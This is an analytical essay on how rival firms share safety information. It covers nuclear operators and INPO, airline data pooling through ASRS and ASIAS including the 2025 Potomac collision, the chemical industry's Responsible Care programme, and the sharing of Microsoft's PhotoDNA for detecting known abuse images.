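Deregulation tested whether this was essential. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete in wholesale electricity markets. Some feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the sold and unsold reactors before and after the sales, and found that safety had improved at the sold ones. According to Hausman's summary of the study, they had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received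 less radiation. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that the same sales raised the plants' output by ten percentage points.

Hausman argues that a nuclear plant is cheap to run once built, so a competitive owner loses large profits whenever the plant stops. That gives the owner a strong reason to prevent incidents that cause long shutdowns. Regulated utilities may have cared less because regulators set their prices to cover their costs. But the argument depends on a strong regulator that can close unsafe plants, and it may not hold for a plant about to retire.

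The improvement is in dispute. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their result does not show that competition made the plants less safe.

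These studies measured safety, not sharing, so they test INPO only indirectly. No operator left INPO, which is more direct evidence. INPO reported in 2007 that its members still saw a need to exchange operating information, even though some now competed. The fear of a shared disaster also remained. edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger* quotes Bier, a researcher on an NRC study of deregulation, warning that a single serious accident would be disastrous for the whole industry.

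Nuclear plants may also have competed only mildly with each other after deregulation. In these markets they compete largly with coal and gas plants, which cost more to run, so a nuclear plant that becomes more reliable takes few sales from another. Operators kept sharing under these conditions, but they might not have if each had been trying to take the others' customers with a better reactor.

### New reactor companies and a weaker regulator

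New reactor companies may now be putting this sharing to a harder test. In January 2026 the United States had 94 reactors at 55 plants, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026), and every utility that runs one belonged to INPO. Dozens of companies want to build new types of reactor, and many have never built a reactor. Camacho reported in April that of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Oklo hoped to join, possibly that year. Aalo Atomics thought it too early to commit, partly because INPO had developed its methods for much larger reactors and the NRC had not yet settled how it would oversee small ones.

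The start-ups have weaker reasons to join than the utilities had in 1979. Most have no operating experience to exchange, and they have not yet seen INPO save them money. They also compete with each other on reactor design, which the utilities never did. Devanney adds that the big utilities control INPO and have little interest in welcoming new competitors. However, a serious accident at a start-up would hurt the utilities too, so they have good reason to want the start-ups as members. INPO has invited the start-ups to join a committee that advises it on new plants, and has signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies.

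Meanwhile, the NRC is reducing its own inspections. In March 2026, it voted for changes that, together with earlier and planned ones, cut routine inspection hours by 38%. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the cuts by citing the industry's improved performance and says resident inspectors will stay at every plant. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports a 50% reduction in security inspections. By 2028, plant owners will also lead the mock attacks that test their own guards, with the NRC observing, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

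The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's assessments are far more intrusive than the regulator's and make today's levels of safety possible. Nieh has also defended the inspection cuts by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. But INPO achieved its record alongside a regulator that could close plants, and it needed such a regulator at Peach Bottom. The NRC can still close plants, but with fewer inspections it may be slower to learn when it should. An NRC employee told Nilsen, for *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, that federal inspectors had found significant problems the plants had missed. The employee did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident.

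Insurers may eventually lead the start-ups to join INPO, because they rely heavily on its standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. A company that has only a design on paper does not need that insurance yet.

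## How do rival airlines pool safety data without exposing themselves?

Airlines pool their safety records even though they compete for the same passengers, whereas nuclear plants rarely take customers from one another. U.S. airlines began doing this after a 1974 crash that the airline might have avoided if it had known about another company's experience.

### The warning that stayed inside United

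On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud and turbulence. A controller cleared it for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. The captain thought this meant he could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, which was safe only closer to the airport. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, and everyone on board died.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) recounts that the crew told United's new Flight Safety Awareness Program, which took anonymous reports. United warned its own pilots and contacted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, but there was no accepted way to warn pilots at other airlines. When United asked several of its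 pilots to read the approach chart, they all read it correctly, so the airline saw no need to recommend changes to the FAA. It doesn't seem to have kept quiet to gain an advantage.

A better way for airlines to share safety information might have saved Flight 514, but this is far from certain. TWA itself had warned the FAA in 1970 that unclear approach clearances were potentially disastrous, and the US Air Force had questioned the procedures in 1967. The FAA cautioned its controllers but never cleared up the confusion. The reforms that followed mostly addressed the airlines' inability to learn from each other, rather than the FAA's failure to resolve a problem it knew about.

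### Why pilots send their reports to NASA

Pilots and controllers often kept quiet about dangerous mistakes because they feared punishment. In May 1975, the FAA announced a confidential reporting programme that promised not to punish them, but the reports would have gone to the FAA itself, which enforced the rules. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which also does aeronautical research, to collect them instead. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that NASA suited the role because it had no power to regulate or punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for it and grants immunity to people who report, while NASA sets its policy and runs it.

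A NASA analyst reads each report and removes anything that could identify the person who sent it. NASA publishes a selection in a database that anyone can search, and alerts organisations that could fix a reported problem. According to Billings, NASA received 1,464 reports in the first quarter and issued 130 alert bulletins. It got 108 replies, and in 70 of them the organisation reported that somebody was taking action.

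The FAA may not use a report to punish anyone unless it concerns a crime or an accident, according to the pilots' association AOPA. Pilots who report promptly also get some protection if they broke a rule by mistake, which gives them a selfish reason to report. By 1996 NASA had handled more than 338,000 reports without revealing a reporter's identity. The total number of reports has since passed 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

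Individual employees can report to ASRS without asking their airline, so the system depends less on firms being willing to help their competitors. But it only contains what people notice and choose to report, so it is a poor guide to how often something happens.

### How the airlines began to pool their own records

Airlines later added two programmes of their own. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report problems to their employer, and a committee from the airline, the FAA and the union reviews the reports. Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), an airline routinely analyses flight recorder data from ordinary flights, so it can detect a badly flown approach even if the crew doesn't report it.

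In 1996, two crashes, ValuJet 592 and TWA 800, killed 340 people within ten weeks. A White House commission then told the FAA to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% within a decade. The industry and government set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997 with the same target. CAST's members studied why aircraft had crashed and agreed on voluntary changes to equipment, training and procedures.

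As crashes became rarer, CAST had fewer of them to learn from. In October 2007, the FAA and the industry launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) to look for danger in the records of flights that had landed safely. ASIAS says seven airlines joined at the start, although McCollum puts the number at four in *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*. By the program's fifteenth anniversary, 46 airlines that operated over 99% of U.S. airline flights were contributing data.

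Pooling data matters most for rare events. Suppose a fault shows up once in 100,000 flights. An operator with 1,000 flights a year would expect to see it once a century and could learn little about it from its own records. A pool of ten million flights would contain about 100 cases, which is enough to show whether they cluster at one airport or in one type of aircraft.

### From the cockpit to a shared finding

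Suppose an airliner is descending over hills when its terrain warning system alerts the crew that they are too close to the ground. The flight recorder stores the warning, and the airline later retrieves it for its FOQA programme. The pilots may also file an ASAP report. At this stage only the airline holds the recorder data, and it knows which flight the data came from.

The airline then sends the data to MITRE, a non-profit company that runs a research centre for the FAA and acts as the neutral intermediary. Rosenkrans (2015), in *Peripheral Vision*, says the data are already de-identified when members submit them, but accident investigators say MITRE de-identifies them. Perhaps the airline removes the crew's identity and MITRE removes the airline's. MITRE checks the data, stores them securely and combines them with radar tracks, weather records and air traffic procedures.

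Members can query the results through a private website, where they can compare their own performance with industry totals but cannot look up a competitor's flights. Steve Charbonneau, a safety official at the business aviation association, told Rosenkrans that he had used the site to identify which runways at Chicago Midway posed a risk of overruns. Members also meet twice a year at a closed conference called InfoShare, where they present their own problems and solutions. About 800 people attended in 2015.

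If a member cannot answer a question using the website, it can propose a "directed study", in which a small team works with more of the raw data. The ASIAS Executive Board, which has members from government and industry, must approve each study. In the first study, MITRE's analysts found that terrain warning equipment was giving warnings that pilots considered wrong or overcautious, which could teach them to ignore a real one. CAST responded with three safety measures, the first in 2009. Airlines outside ASIAS can learn of findings through CAST's measures or safety alerts that the FAA publishes.

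### What stops the data from being used against an airline?

Most of the rules of ASIAS seem designed to reduce the cost and legal risk of sharing (c). FAA officials cannot see data from a particular operator and may not use the pool for enforcement. MITRE, not the FAA, signs the agreement with each member and holds the data, so nobody can obtain them through a freedom-of-information request to the FAA. Members may use the pool only to improve safety, not to compete, punish anyone or support a lawsuit, and they may not discuss it on social media.

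These promises bind only the people who make them, so a lawyer for a dead passenger's family could still ask a court to order an airline to hand over its own records. But the pooled data is less useful to that lawyer once MITRE has removed the names. FAA analyst Corey Stephens told Rosenkrans in 2015 that members had left ASIAS after mergers, but never because somebody had misused their data.

The FAA shares control of ASIAS with the industry, which probably also reassures the airlines. If they gave their records directly to the FAA, they would have to trust the agency not to change its mind. Manufacturers and employee groups also take part. Unions matter because much of the data concerns individual pilots, who would have good reason to resist FOQA if their employers could use it to discipline them.

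The airlines have also limited free-riding. Joining is free, but members must keep contributing at least one type of safety data. Gordon and colleagues' model of computer security lacked this sort of incentive. An airline could still send as little data as possible, but it would save almost nothing by doing so once it has a FOQA programme.

### What airlines still keep from one another

Airlines give up little competitive margin (m) by pooling these records, partly because they customarily don't advertise on safety. If one airline advertised that it had fewer near misses than its competitors, those competitors would have good reason to stop reporting their own. The ban on competitive use of ASIAS data protects this custom, though Savage's point about what passengers notice may be enough to explain why the custom exists.

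Airlines can also share incident data without giving away proprietary technology. A competitor can learn from a terrain warning record that something went wrong on a particular approach, but not how to build a better warning system. Airlines mostly buy such equipment from manufacturers, who keep their designs and can charge for improvements. When ASIAS studies led to redesigned avionics, the airlines had shared evidence that the old equipment caused problems, and no manufacturer had to give its rivals the solution. Volvo, by contrast, gave its rivals the seat belt design itself. AI executives who cite the airlines as a model therefore have a precedent for sharing incidents, but only a weak one for sharing valuable inventions.

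Airlines also benefit when their competitors avoid large disasters, which tend to lower rivals' share prices too. Spillover harm (s) is probably smaller for airlines than for nuclear operators, but a smaller s is enough to justify sharing because m and c are so low.

### Did sharing make flying safer?

The usual evidence is an 83% fall in risk during CAST's first decade, but sources differ on what the figure measures. ASIAS describes it as a fall in the rate of fatal accidents, which CAST reported in autumn 2007. McCollum and Rosenkrans describe it as a fall in "fatality risk", and Rosenkrans gives the period as 1998 to 2008. A fatal accident rate counts a crash that kills one person the same as one that kills everyone on board, whereas fatality risk normally accounts for the number of deaths. None of the three sources explains how CAST calculated the figure.

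The choice of baseline could also make a large difference. CAST began soon after the two disasters of 1996, so if its baseline included that year, part of the fall would probably have happened anyway. A baseline of 1998 would avoid this problem, but fatal airline crashes are so rare that one or two can change the result when the period measured is short.

ASIAS cannot have caused the 83% fall, because it started only as CAST was announcing the fall. CAST deserves some of the credit, and ASRS and the airlines' own reporting programmes may too. Technology also improved. Hassan Shahidi, president of the Flight Safety Foundation, calls terrain warning equipment one of the key contributors to the dramatic decline in fatal accidents. That equipment is designed to prevent the kind of crash that killed the people on Flight 514.

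The evidence is stronger that ASIAS led to particular discoveries. In 2014, CAST adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without waiting for an accident or incident. That year, the FAA also used the data to warn operators about crews who tried to take off with the wing flaps in the wrong position. In 2022, analysts helped redesign an approach at Denver after a decade of work to reduce the risk of collisions between aircraft landing on parallel runways. No one can know how many crashes these changes prevented. CAST next aimed to halve the remaining risk by 2025.

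### The collision near Washington in 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines jet flying for American Airlines was about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, when it collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River. The collision killed all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was following a published route that passed dangerously close to the approach to the jet's runway.

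*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, shows how much evidence of this danger already existed. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. Many of these encounters may have been routine, because pilots are allowed to fly that close if they can see the other aircraft. But in 85 cases, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Pilots had also filed 85 ASAP reports of close calls with helicopters there since 2020.

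Each organisation had a different part of the evidence, as the investigators found.

| Organisation | What it had before the collision | What it made of it |
|---|---|---|
| PSA Airlines | Its own pilots' reports and recorder data, and ASIAS results that were three to six months old | No heightened risk of hitting a helicopter |
| ASIAS | Data from many airlines, and radar-based measurements that it did not actively monitor | Some risk near two bridges farther from the airport |
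| US Army | No routine analysis of its helicopters' flight data, and no membership of ASIAS | No near misses on file for the area |
| FAA's air traffic organisation | Radar data, controllers' reports and some airline data | Did not identify the risk |

PSA contributed data to ASIAS, reviewed the results every month and attended InfoShare, as a member should, but it could not see the measurements of how close aircraft were coming to each other. The recorder data was also incomplete. An airliner's collision-avoidance system gives no instructions to climb or descend below about 900 feet, because too many would be false alarms. It still gives a simpler warning of nearby traffic, but about half of the airliners using the airport were not set up to record that warning for FOQA. The pool therefore contained the least information about the last part of the approach, where the collision happened.

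The FAA had the least excuse. One of its computer systems flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, which includes a few months after the collision. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision and mostly checked whether people had followed the rules. After a near miss in 2013, controllers at the airport proposed moving or removing the helicopter route, and they later proposed marking dangerous spots on pilots' charts. The FAA left the route where it was and rejected the marks because its chart rules reserved them for hazards on the ground.

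Helicopter operators were also largely unaware that they were setting off collision alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out. De-identified totals are good for finding a dangerous approach, but an operator can't learn from them that its own helicopter was involved, and the FAA had no established way to tell it. INPO, by contrast, knows which plant had a problem and can send a team back to check the fix.

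The investigators blamed the collision mainly on the position of the route, the FAA's failure to review it and act on warnings, and too much reliance on pilots seeing each other. They also blamed errors by the helicopter crew and an overloaded control tower. They listed the lack of effective data sharing and analysis among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as only a contributing factor. That seems right, because the FAA could have moved the route with the information it already had. More sharing would have helped most by giving PSA and the Army enough evidence to press for a change themselves.

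Even the investigators had trouble with the data. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, explains that estimates of the number of close encounters conflicted, partly because there was no standard definition of one. The investigators also received only summaries of pilots' and controllers' voluntary reports, because of the rules that protect airlines and their employees.

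The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of where such encounters happen. It also wants the FAA to tell everyone involved in a near miss while the data are still available, and the Army to start monitoring its helicopters' flight data near busy airports. A public database would be a major change from ASIAS's closed model. But it could use the FAA's own radar data, so the airlines could keep their pilots' reports confidential.

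The FAA removed the section of the route near the airport soon after the collision, but it has been slower to accept some wider reforms. Ryan (2026) reports in *NTSB*, for the aviation news site AVweb, that the board judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable, including one about equipment that would show pilots the position of nearby aircraft. The National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* (November 2026) reports that a separate review for Congress found that the FAA had not consistently used the safety information available to it and that some hazards around the airport remained.

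## Did Responsible Care make chemical companies safer?

Through a joint programme called Responsible Care, chemical companies tried to share good management, which is less definite than the flight records that airlines share. The programme began in Canada, reached the United States in 1989 and had spread to 45 countries by 2000. Its effects are easier to measure than those of INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, because many American chemical companies never joined and researchers can compare them with the members. These comparisons suggest that the programme did not reduce pollution but may have reduced accidents.

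### How Bhopal changed the industry

In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster also hurt chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. Bhopal was only one cause, since an explosion at a chemical factory in Seveso, Italy, and the discovery of buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State had already alarmed people.

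In the early 1980s, Dow Canada measured public opinion at different distances from its plants, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004) in *Responsible Care*. People within six kilometres had specific opinions about Dow, but people farther away judged it by the industry as a whole rather than by its own record. Accidents at other firms could also cost a company money. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that this spillover harm grew after a major crisis in the industry.

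Canada's chemical producers wrote a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979, but signing it was voluntary. Several companies refused because their lawyers feared that a judge would use the statement as a standard of care after an accident. After the Bhopal disaster, the Canadian association made signing a condition of membership, partly in the hope of avoiding stricter laws. The American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, adopted its own version five years after the disaster.

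### What members had to do, and what they shared

Every member of the American association had to accept ten guiding principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution, process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions), workers' health, distribution, and the safety of products after sale. They prescribed procedures rather than results. The pollution code, for example, required an "ongoing reduction" in waste but did not specify how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report.

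The tenth principle of Responsible Care was that members should share their experience and help others who make, use, transport or dispose of chemicals. The American association held workshops on the latest methods of environmental management. Its Canadian counterpart ran training on each code, published user guides and organised regional "leadership groups", where companies exchanged information and put pressure on laggards.

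Members also passed their methods on to the firms that carried and sold their chemicals. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes a study of 16 mid-sized members, all of which had begun to audit their carriers' safety. Several trained their distributors, and a few stopped using distributors that fell short. Responsible Care had a much less consistent effect inside members' own plants. Some members did little more than write down their existing practices, while others spoke of "a whole new way of thinking".

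Companies gave up very little in most of this sharing. A company that explains how it organises an emergency drill does not reveal how it makes its products, so m, the competitive margin it loses, is close to zero. King and Lenox suggest that a very large company such as Du Pont might go further and give proprietary technology to weaker firms, because it bears so much of the damage when the industry's reputation suffers, but they give no example.

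The association was reluctant to punish its members. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limited the penalties it could impose, and unlike INPO it did not send teams to inspect its members. At first, only a hired consultant knew how far each company had got in implementing the codes.

Outsiders also had trouble getting information. For LaPlante's *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (1998), campaigners from the Public Interest Research Groups (PIRG) telephoned 187 facilities belonging to members and asked seven basic questions about the chemicals there. Only 42 facilities, or 22%, answered all seven, although the programme's principles commit members to responding to the community's concerns. At another 72 facilities, the callers could not reach anyone able to answer.

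### Dirtier members and slower progress

King and Lenox ran the first large test of whether the programme worked. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of emissions that American factories must report. The trade association had opposed the law that created this register, without which the study would have been impossible.

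The researchers first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the size of spill that companies must report to the authorities. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a facility of a given size in a given sector would normally emit each year, and gave every facility a score:

relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − expected weighted emissions

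A positive score means a facility was dirtier than others of its size and type. King and Lenox averaged each firm's facility scores, giving larger facilities more weight.

Firms with higher scores were more likely to be members in 1990, as were firms in more polluting sectors, larger and better-known firms, and firms that concentrated on chemicals. Companies already in the trade association had to adopt Responsible Care, so the 1990 result does not show that dirty firms sought it out. But firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than those that stayed out.

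Economists call this adverse selection, which happens when an arrangement attracts bad participants because there is no way to distinguish them from good ones. A dirty firm that joined could present itself as responsible, and outsiders could not easily tell it apart from a clean one. A more innocent explanation is that dirty firms joined because they had the most to learn. A programme for sharing good practice should attract such firms, but it should then help them improve faster.

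King and Lenox found no sign of this. In their main models, members' relative emissions improved more slowly than those of non-members from 1990 to 1996. The gap was statistically significant but small, roughly a tenth of the standard deviation in firms' annual improvement. The result fits moral hazard, where firms take less care because they are protected from the consequences. A member that enjoys a better reputation whatever it does has less reason to pay for cleaner equipment.

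The gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used fixed effects, a method that removes all lasting differences between firms. This weakens the claim that membership slowed firms down. However, the method estimates the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did, so it was a poor test of whether the programme did harm. It also gave no evidence that the programme helped.

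Responsible Care looks worse when members' progress is compared with the years before 1990. From 1987 to 1989, members of the association cut their total weighted emissions at about the same rate as other firms. After the programme began, other firms' annual rate of reduction rose by around 11 percentage points, but members' rose by only about two. The results for individual facilities were more favourable to members. Their facilities did start cutting emissions faster, but the increase was still smaller than at other firms' facilities. This difference remained statistically significant when fixed effects were included.

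Members were still getting cleaner, since the whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by turning critics' attention to the firms outside it. That benefit would come from public pressure on non-members, not from anything members taught one another. They also could not observe the sharing itself, and measured only the effect of belonging to a programme that combined workshops with codes, publicity and some protection from criticism.

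### More pollution but fewer accidents

A simple comparison of members and non-members can mislead, because firms choose whether to join. If the firms that join are those that find it hardest to cut pollution, the programme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, factors that affect whether a firm joins but do not directly affect pollution at the plant under study.

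The researchers used the circumstances of a firm's other plants. If, for example, local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs the company less because it has already done some of the work. But that pressure does not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. The method assumes that Dow does not use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant more cheaply. The researchers ran statistical checks on this assumption, but it is awkward in a study of a programme meant to spread know-how between companies.

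Their working paper covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7 to 9% higher than that of equivalent non-members. With a larger sample of 3,278 plants, the same two economists later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership would have cancelled out roughly four years of progress. They agree with King and Lenox that the programme did not make members cleaner, but they also found that it made them dirtier.

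Their study of accidents, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), suggests the opposite. It covered 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years, and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But members may have run more dangerous plants to begin with, so the economists again looked for an instrument.

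This time they used the share of a firm's toxic emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants. The government was already forcing firms to cut those pollutants, so a firm with a high share gave up less by joining a programme that also required cuts. The equipment that removes such pollutants from exhaust gases does little to prevent explosions or falls, so the share should not have affected accidents directly.

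The resulting estimates for members' plants appear in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

| Accidents per 100 plants a year | Without Responsible Care | With Responsible Care | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Process safety accidents and those linked to breaches of the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
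| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

The first row implies that membership cut serious accidents by 69%, which is probably far too high. It would mean that, without the programme, members' plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members' plants actually did. The second row covers only some of the accidents in the first, yet its estimated rate without the programme is higher, which is impossible. The model is clearly imprecise, perhaps because it is based on just 304 accidents. The first two differences are statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, and the effect on fatal accidents is not significant even at that level.

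The economists also compared members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar measured characteristics. This method cannot account for hidden differences between the plants, but it gave a more believable reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Compared with the members' actual accident rate, that would be a fall of a little under 30%. The economists value even this smaller effect at $180 million a year. They seem to have applied it to all 1,037 plants that ever belonged. The true saving would be lower, because their data contain fewer than 700 members' plants in an average year.

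Both sets of results could be right. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that a firm benefits directly from having fewer accidents because it pays less in liability and insurance. Preventing accidents can also be fairly cheap when it mostly takes senior managers' attention, which the programme encouraged by making chief executives sign reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and firms gained little from reducing emissions that the law still allowed. If this explanation is correct, shared advice works best when the recipient already has a selfish reason to follow it.

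*Irresponsible Care*, a critical report by PIRG, counted at least 25,188 accidents at members' facilities since 1990, or about 1,800 a year, with no sign of a decline. This count must include many incidents too small for the economists' study. It is also not evidence against the study's result, because PIRG did not estimate how many accidents the same facilities would have had outside the programme.

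### Did outside inspectors help?

The American association became stricter over time. In 1996 it began giving a board committee the names of companies that were falling behind, and staff and board members urged those companies to do more. According to Nash, some firms reportedly resigned under this pressure. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and circulate the ranking among them. Members could also ask a visiting team to verify their management systems, and about half had done so by July of that year. The team checked, for example, whether a company had a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked.

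Chemical distributors set up a stricter programme modelled on Responsible Care. Their association made outside audits compulsory and expelled nine companies that refused them. Distributors had a commercial reason to accept the audits, because the manufacturers that supplied them were already demanding inspections and could switch to other distributors. The manufacturers' own association lacked this leverage, because its members could leave and still sell chemicals.

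In 2002 the manufacturers' association announced that its members would also need certification from independent auditors. The system started in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Certificates last three years. Andrew King, who co-wrote the 2000 study, believed that his research had helped bring about the change. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that the reforms seemed to be having a positive effect.

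Later studies have not supported his optimism. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after certification with the change at other plants over the same period, and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same approach for 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement. It also tested only what certification added, so the original programme may still have prevented accidents.

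One likely reason for these results is that the auditors certify a company's management system but don't set limits on emissions or accidents. A company can have excellent procedures for setting targets and still set easy ones. Another likely reason is that the law came to require much of the same work from non-members. Government rules covered only 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 but 75% by 2002.

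Certification did give the association clearer grounds for expelling a company. Critics had doubted the threat of expulsion because the association had never carried it out. Moffet and colleagues note, however, that an association loses its influence over a company it expels, while the public continues to blame the whole industry for that company's accidents. The Canadian association did ask one member to leave, for failing to consult the public as the programme required.

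Responsible Care is still a condition of membership in the American Chemistry Council. Bertrand, one of the council's senior directors, told Congress that it has more than 150 member companies. The council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) reports over 2,000 outside audits since 2004, and says that since 2017 the most serious class of process safety events has fallen by 24% and employees' rate of injury and illness by 26%. The council does not compare these results with those of non-members, whose safety may have improved just as much. Canada's association, which started the programme, agreed in February 2026 to make the American certification system the only one its members can use, according to Chemical Processing's *ACC, Canada's CIAC Align Responsible Care Certifications* (2026).

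## How did rival online platforms come to share PhotoDNA and databases of known abuse images?

Chemical companies mostly shared advice, which a member could easily ignore. Online platforms have shared a tool, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, and the lists of known child abuse images that it checks pictures against. Microsoft began giving PhotoDNA away in 2009, and the lists come mainly from child protection organisations.

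### How Microsoft gave the program away

Abuse images often circulate for years after the crime. A platform can recognise an exact copy of a file with a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes completely with any change to the file. But many platforms resize photographs when users post them, so copies of the same image soon stop matching.

Microsoft's researchers created PhotoDNA to solve this problem, and Hany Farid, an expert on digital images at Dartmouth College, developed it further. In December 2009, Microsoft (2009) announced that it was donating the program to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that collects reports of online child abuse in the United States. NCMEC could then offer it to other online services. The project at first covered only the worst images NCMEC knew of, all showing children who had not reached puberty.

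In 2011 Facebook became the first outside platform to adopt PhotoDNA. In *Facebook Fights Child Exploitation with Microsoft Technology*, Doerr hoped that others would follow, because offenders used more than one platform. Microsoft launched a free cloud service in 2015, which made PhotoDNA practical for smaller companies.

Microsoft released a free version for video in 2018. By then, over 200 organisations were using PhotoDNA, according to Microsoft's *How PhotoDNA for Video is being used to fight online child exploitation*. The video version hashes selected frames and needs only one match, so it can find a clip hidden inside a cartoon. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, had sometimes spent hours looking through a suspicious video, but with the new version they often needed only a minute or two.

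Microsoft offers PhotoDNA free to "qualified" organisations but controls its use through a licence. The licence used to allow searches only for child abuse material, but it now also covers terrorist content and intimate images of adults shared without their consent. Companies can get a sublicence, usually within a week, from the Tech Coalition, an industry group against online child abuse whose 60 members include Microsoft, Google and Meta. In 2025, 41 companies obtained licences through the coalition's programme for non-members.

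Meta went further and released its own hashing tools, PDQ for images and TMK+PDQF for video, as open-source software. Anyone can inspect and adapt them without asking Meta, so they are much closer than PhotoDNA to what Harhoff and colleagues call free revealing. But of the 57 companies that answered a survey for the Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025*, 37 used PhotoDNA and only 13 used PDQ. PhotoDNA had a long head start, and child protection organisations had already built large lists in its format.

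### How PhotoDNA recognises an altered copy

PhotoDNA produces a perceptual hash, so images that look alike get similar hashes. Microsoft describes the method in the Tech Coalition's *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM* (child sexual abuse material). The program turns an image grey, divides it into blocks and gives each block a number that reflects its shading. These numbers form the hash. To compare two images, the program measures the distance between their hashes, and each company sets the distance below which it treats the images as the same.

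To simplify, suppose an image has only four blocks, with values of 200, 120, 60 and 30. A smaller copy might have values of 198, 121, 61 and 30. Adding up the differences gives a distance of 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4. An unrelated picture with values of 90, 180, 75 and 140 would be at a distance of 295 from the original. A threshold of 10 would therefore match the copy but not the unrelated picture.

Now suppose someone crops the image heavily and the distance rises to 40. The company would miss this copy with a threshold of 10 and catch it with a threshold of 50, but the higher threshold would also flag an innocent picture at a distance of 45. Even if only one in ten million images matched wrongly, a company that checked a billion images a day would flag 100 innocent ones daily. Many companies therefore have a person look at each match before reporting it.

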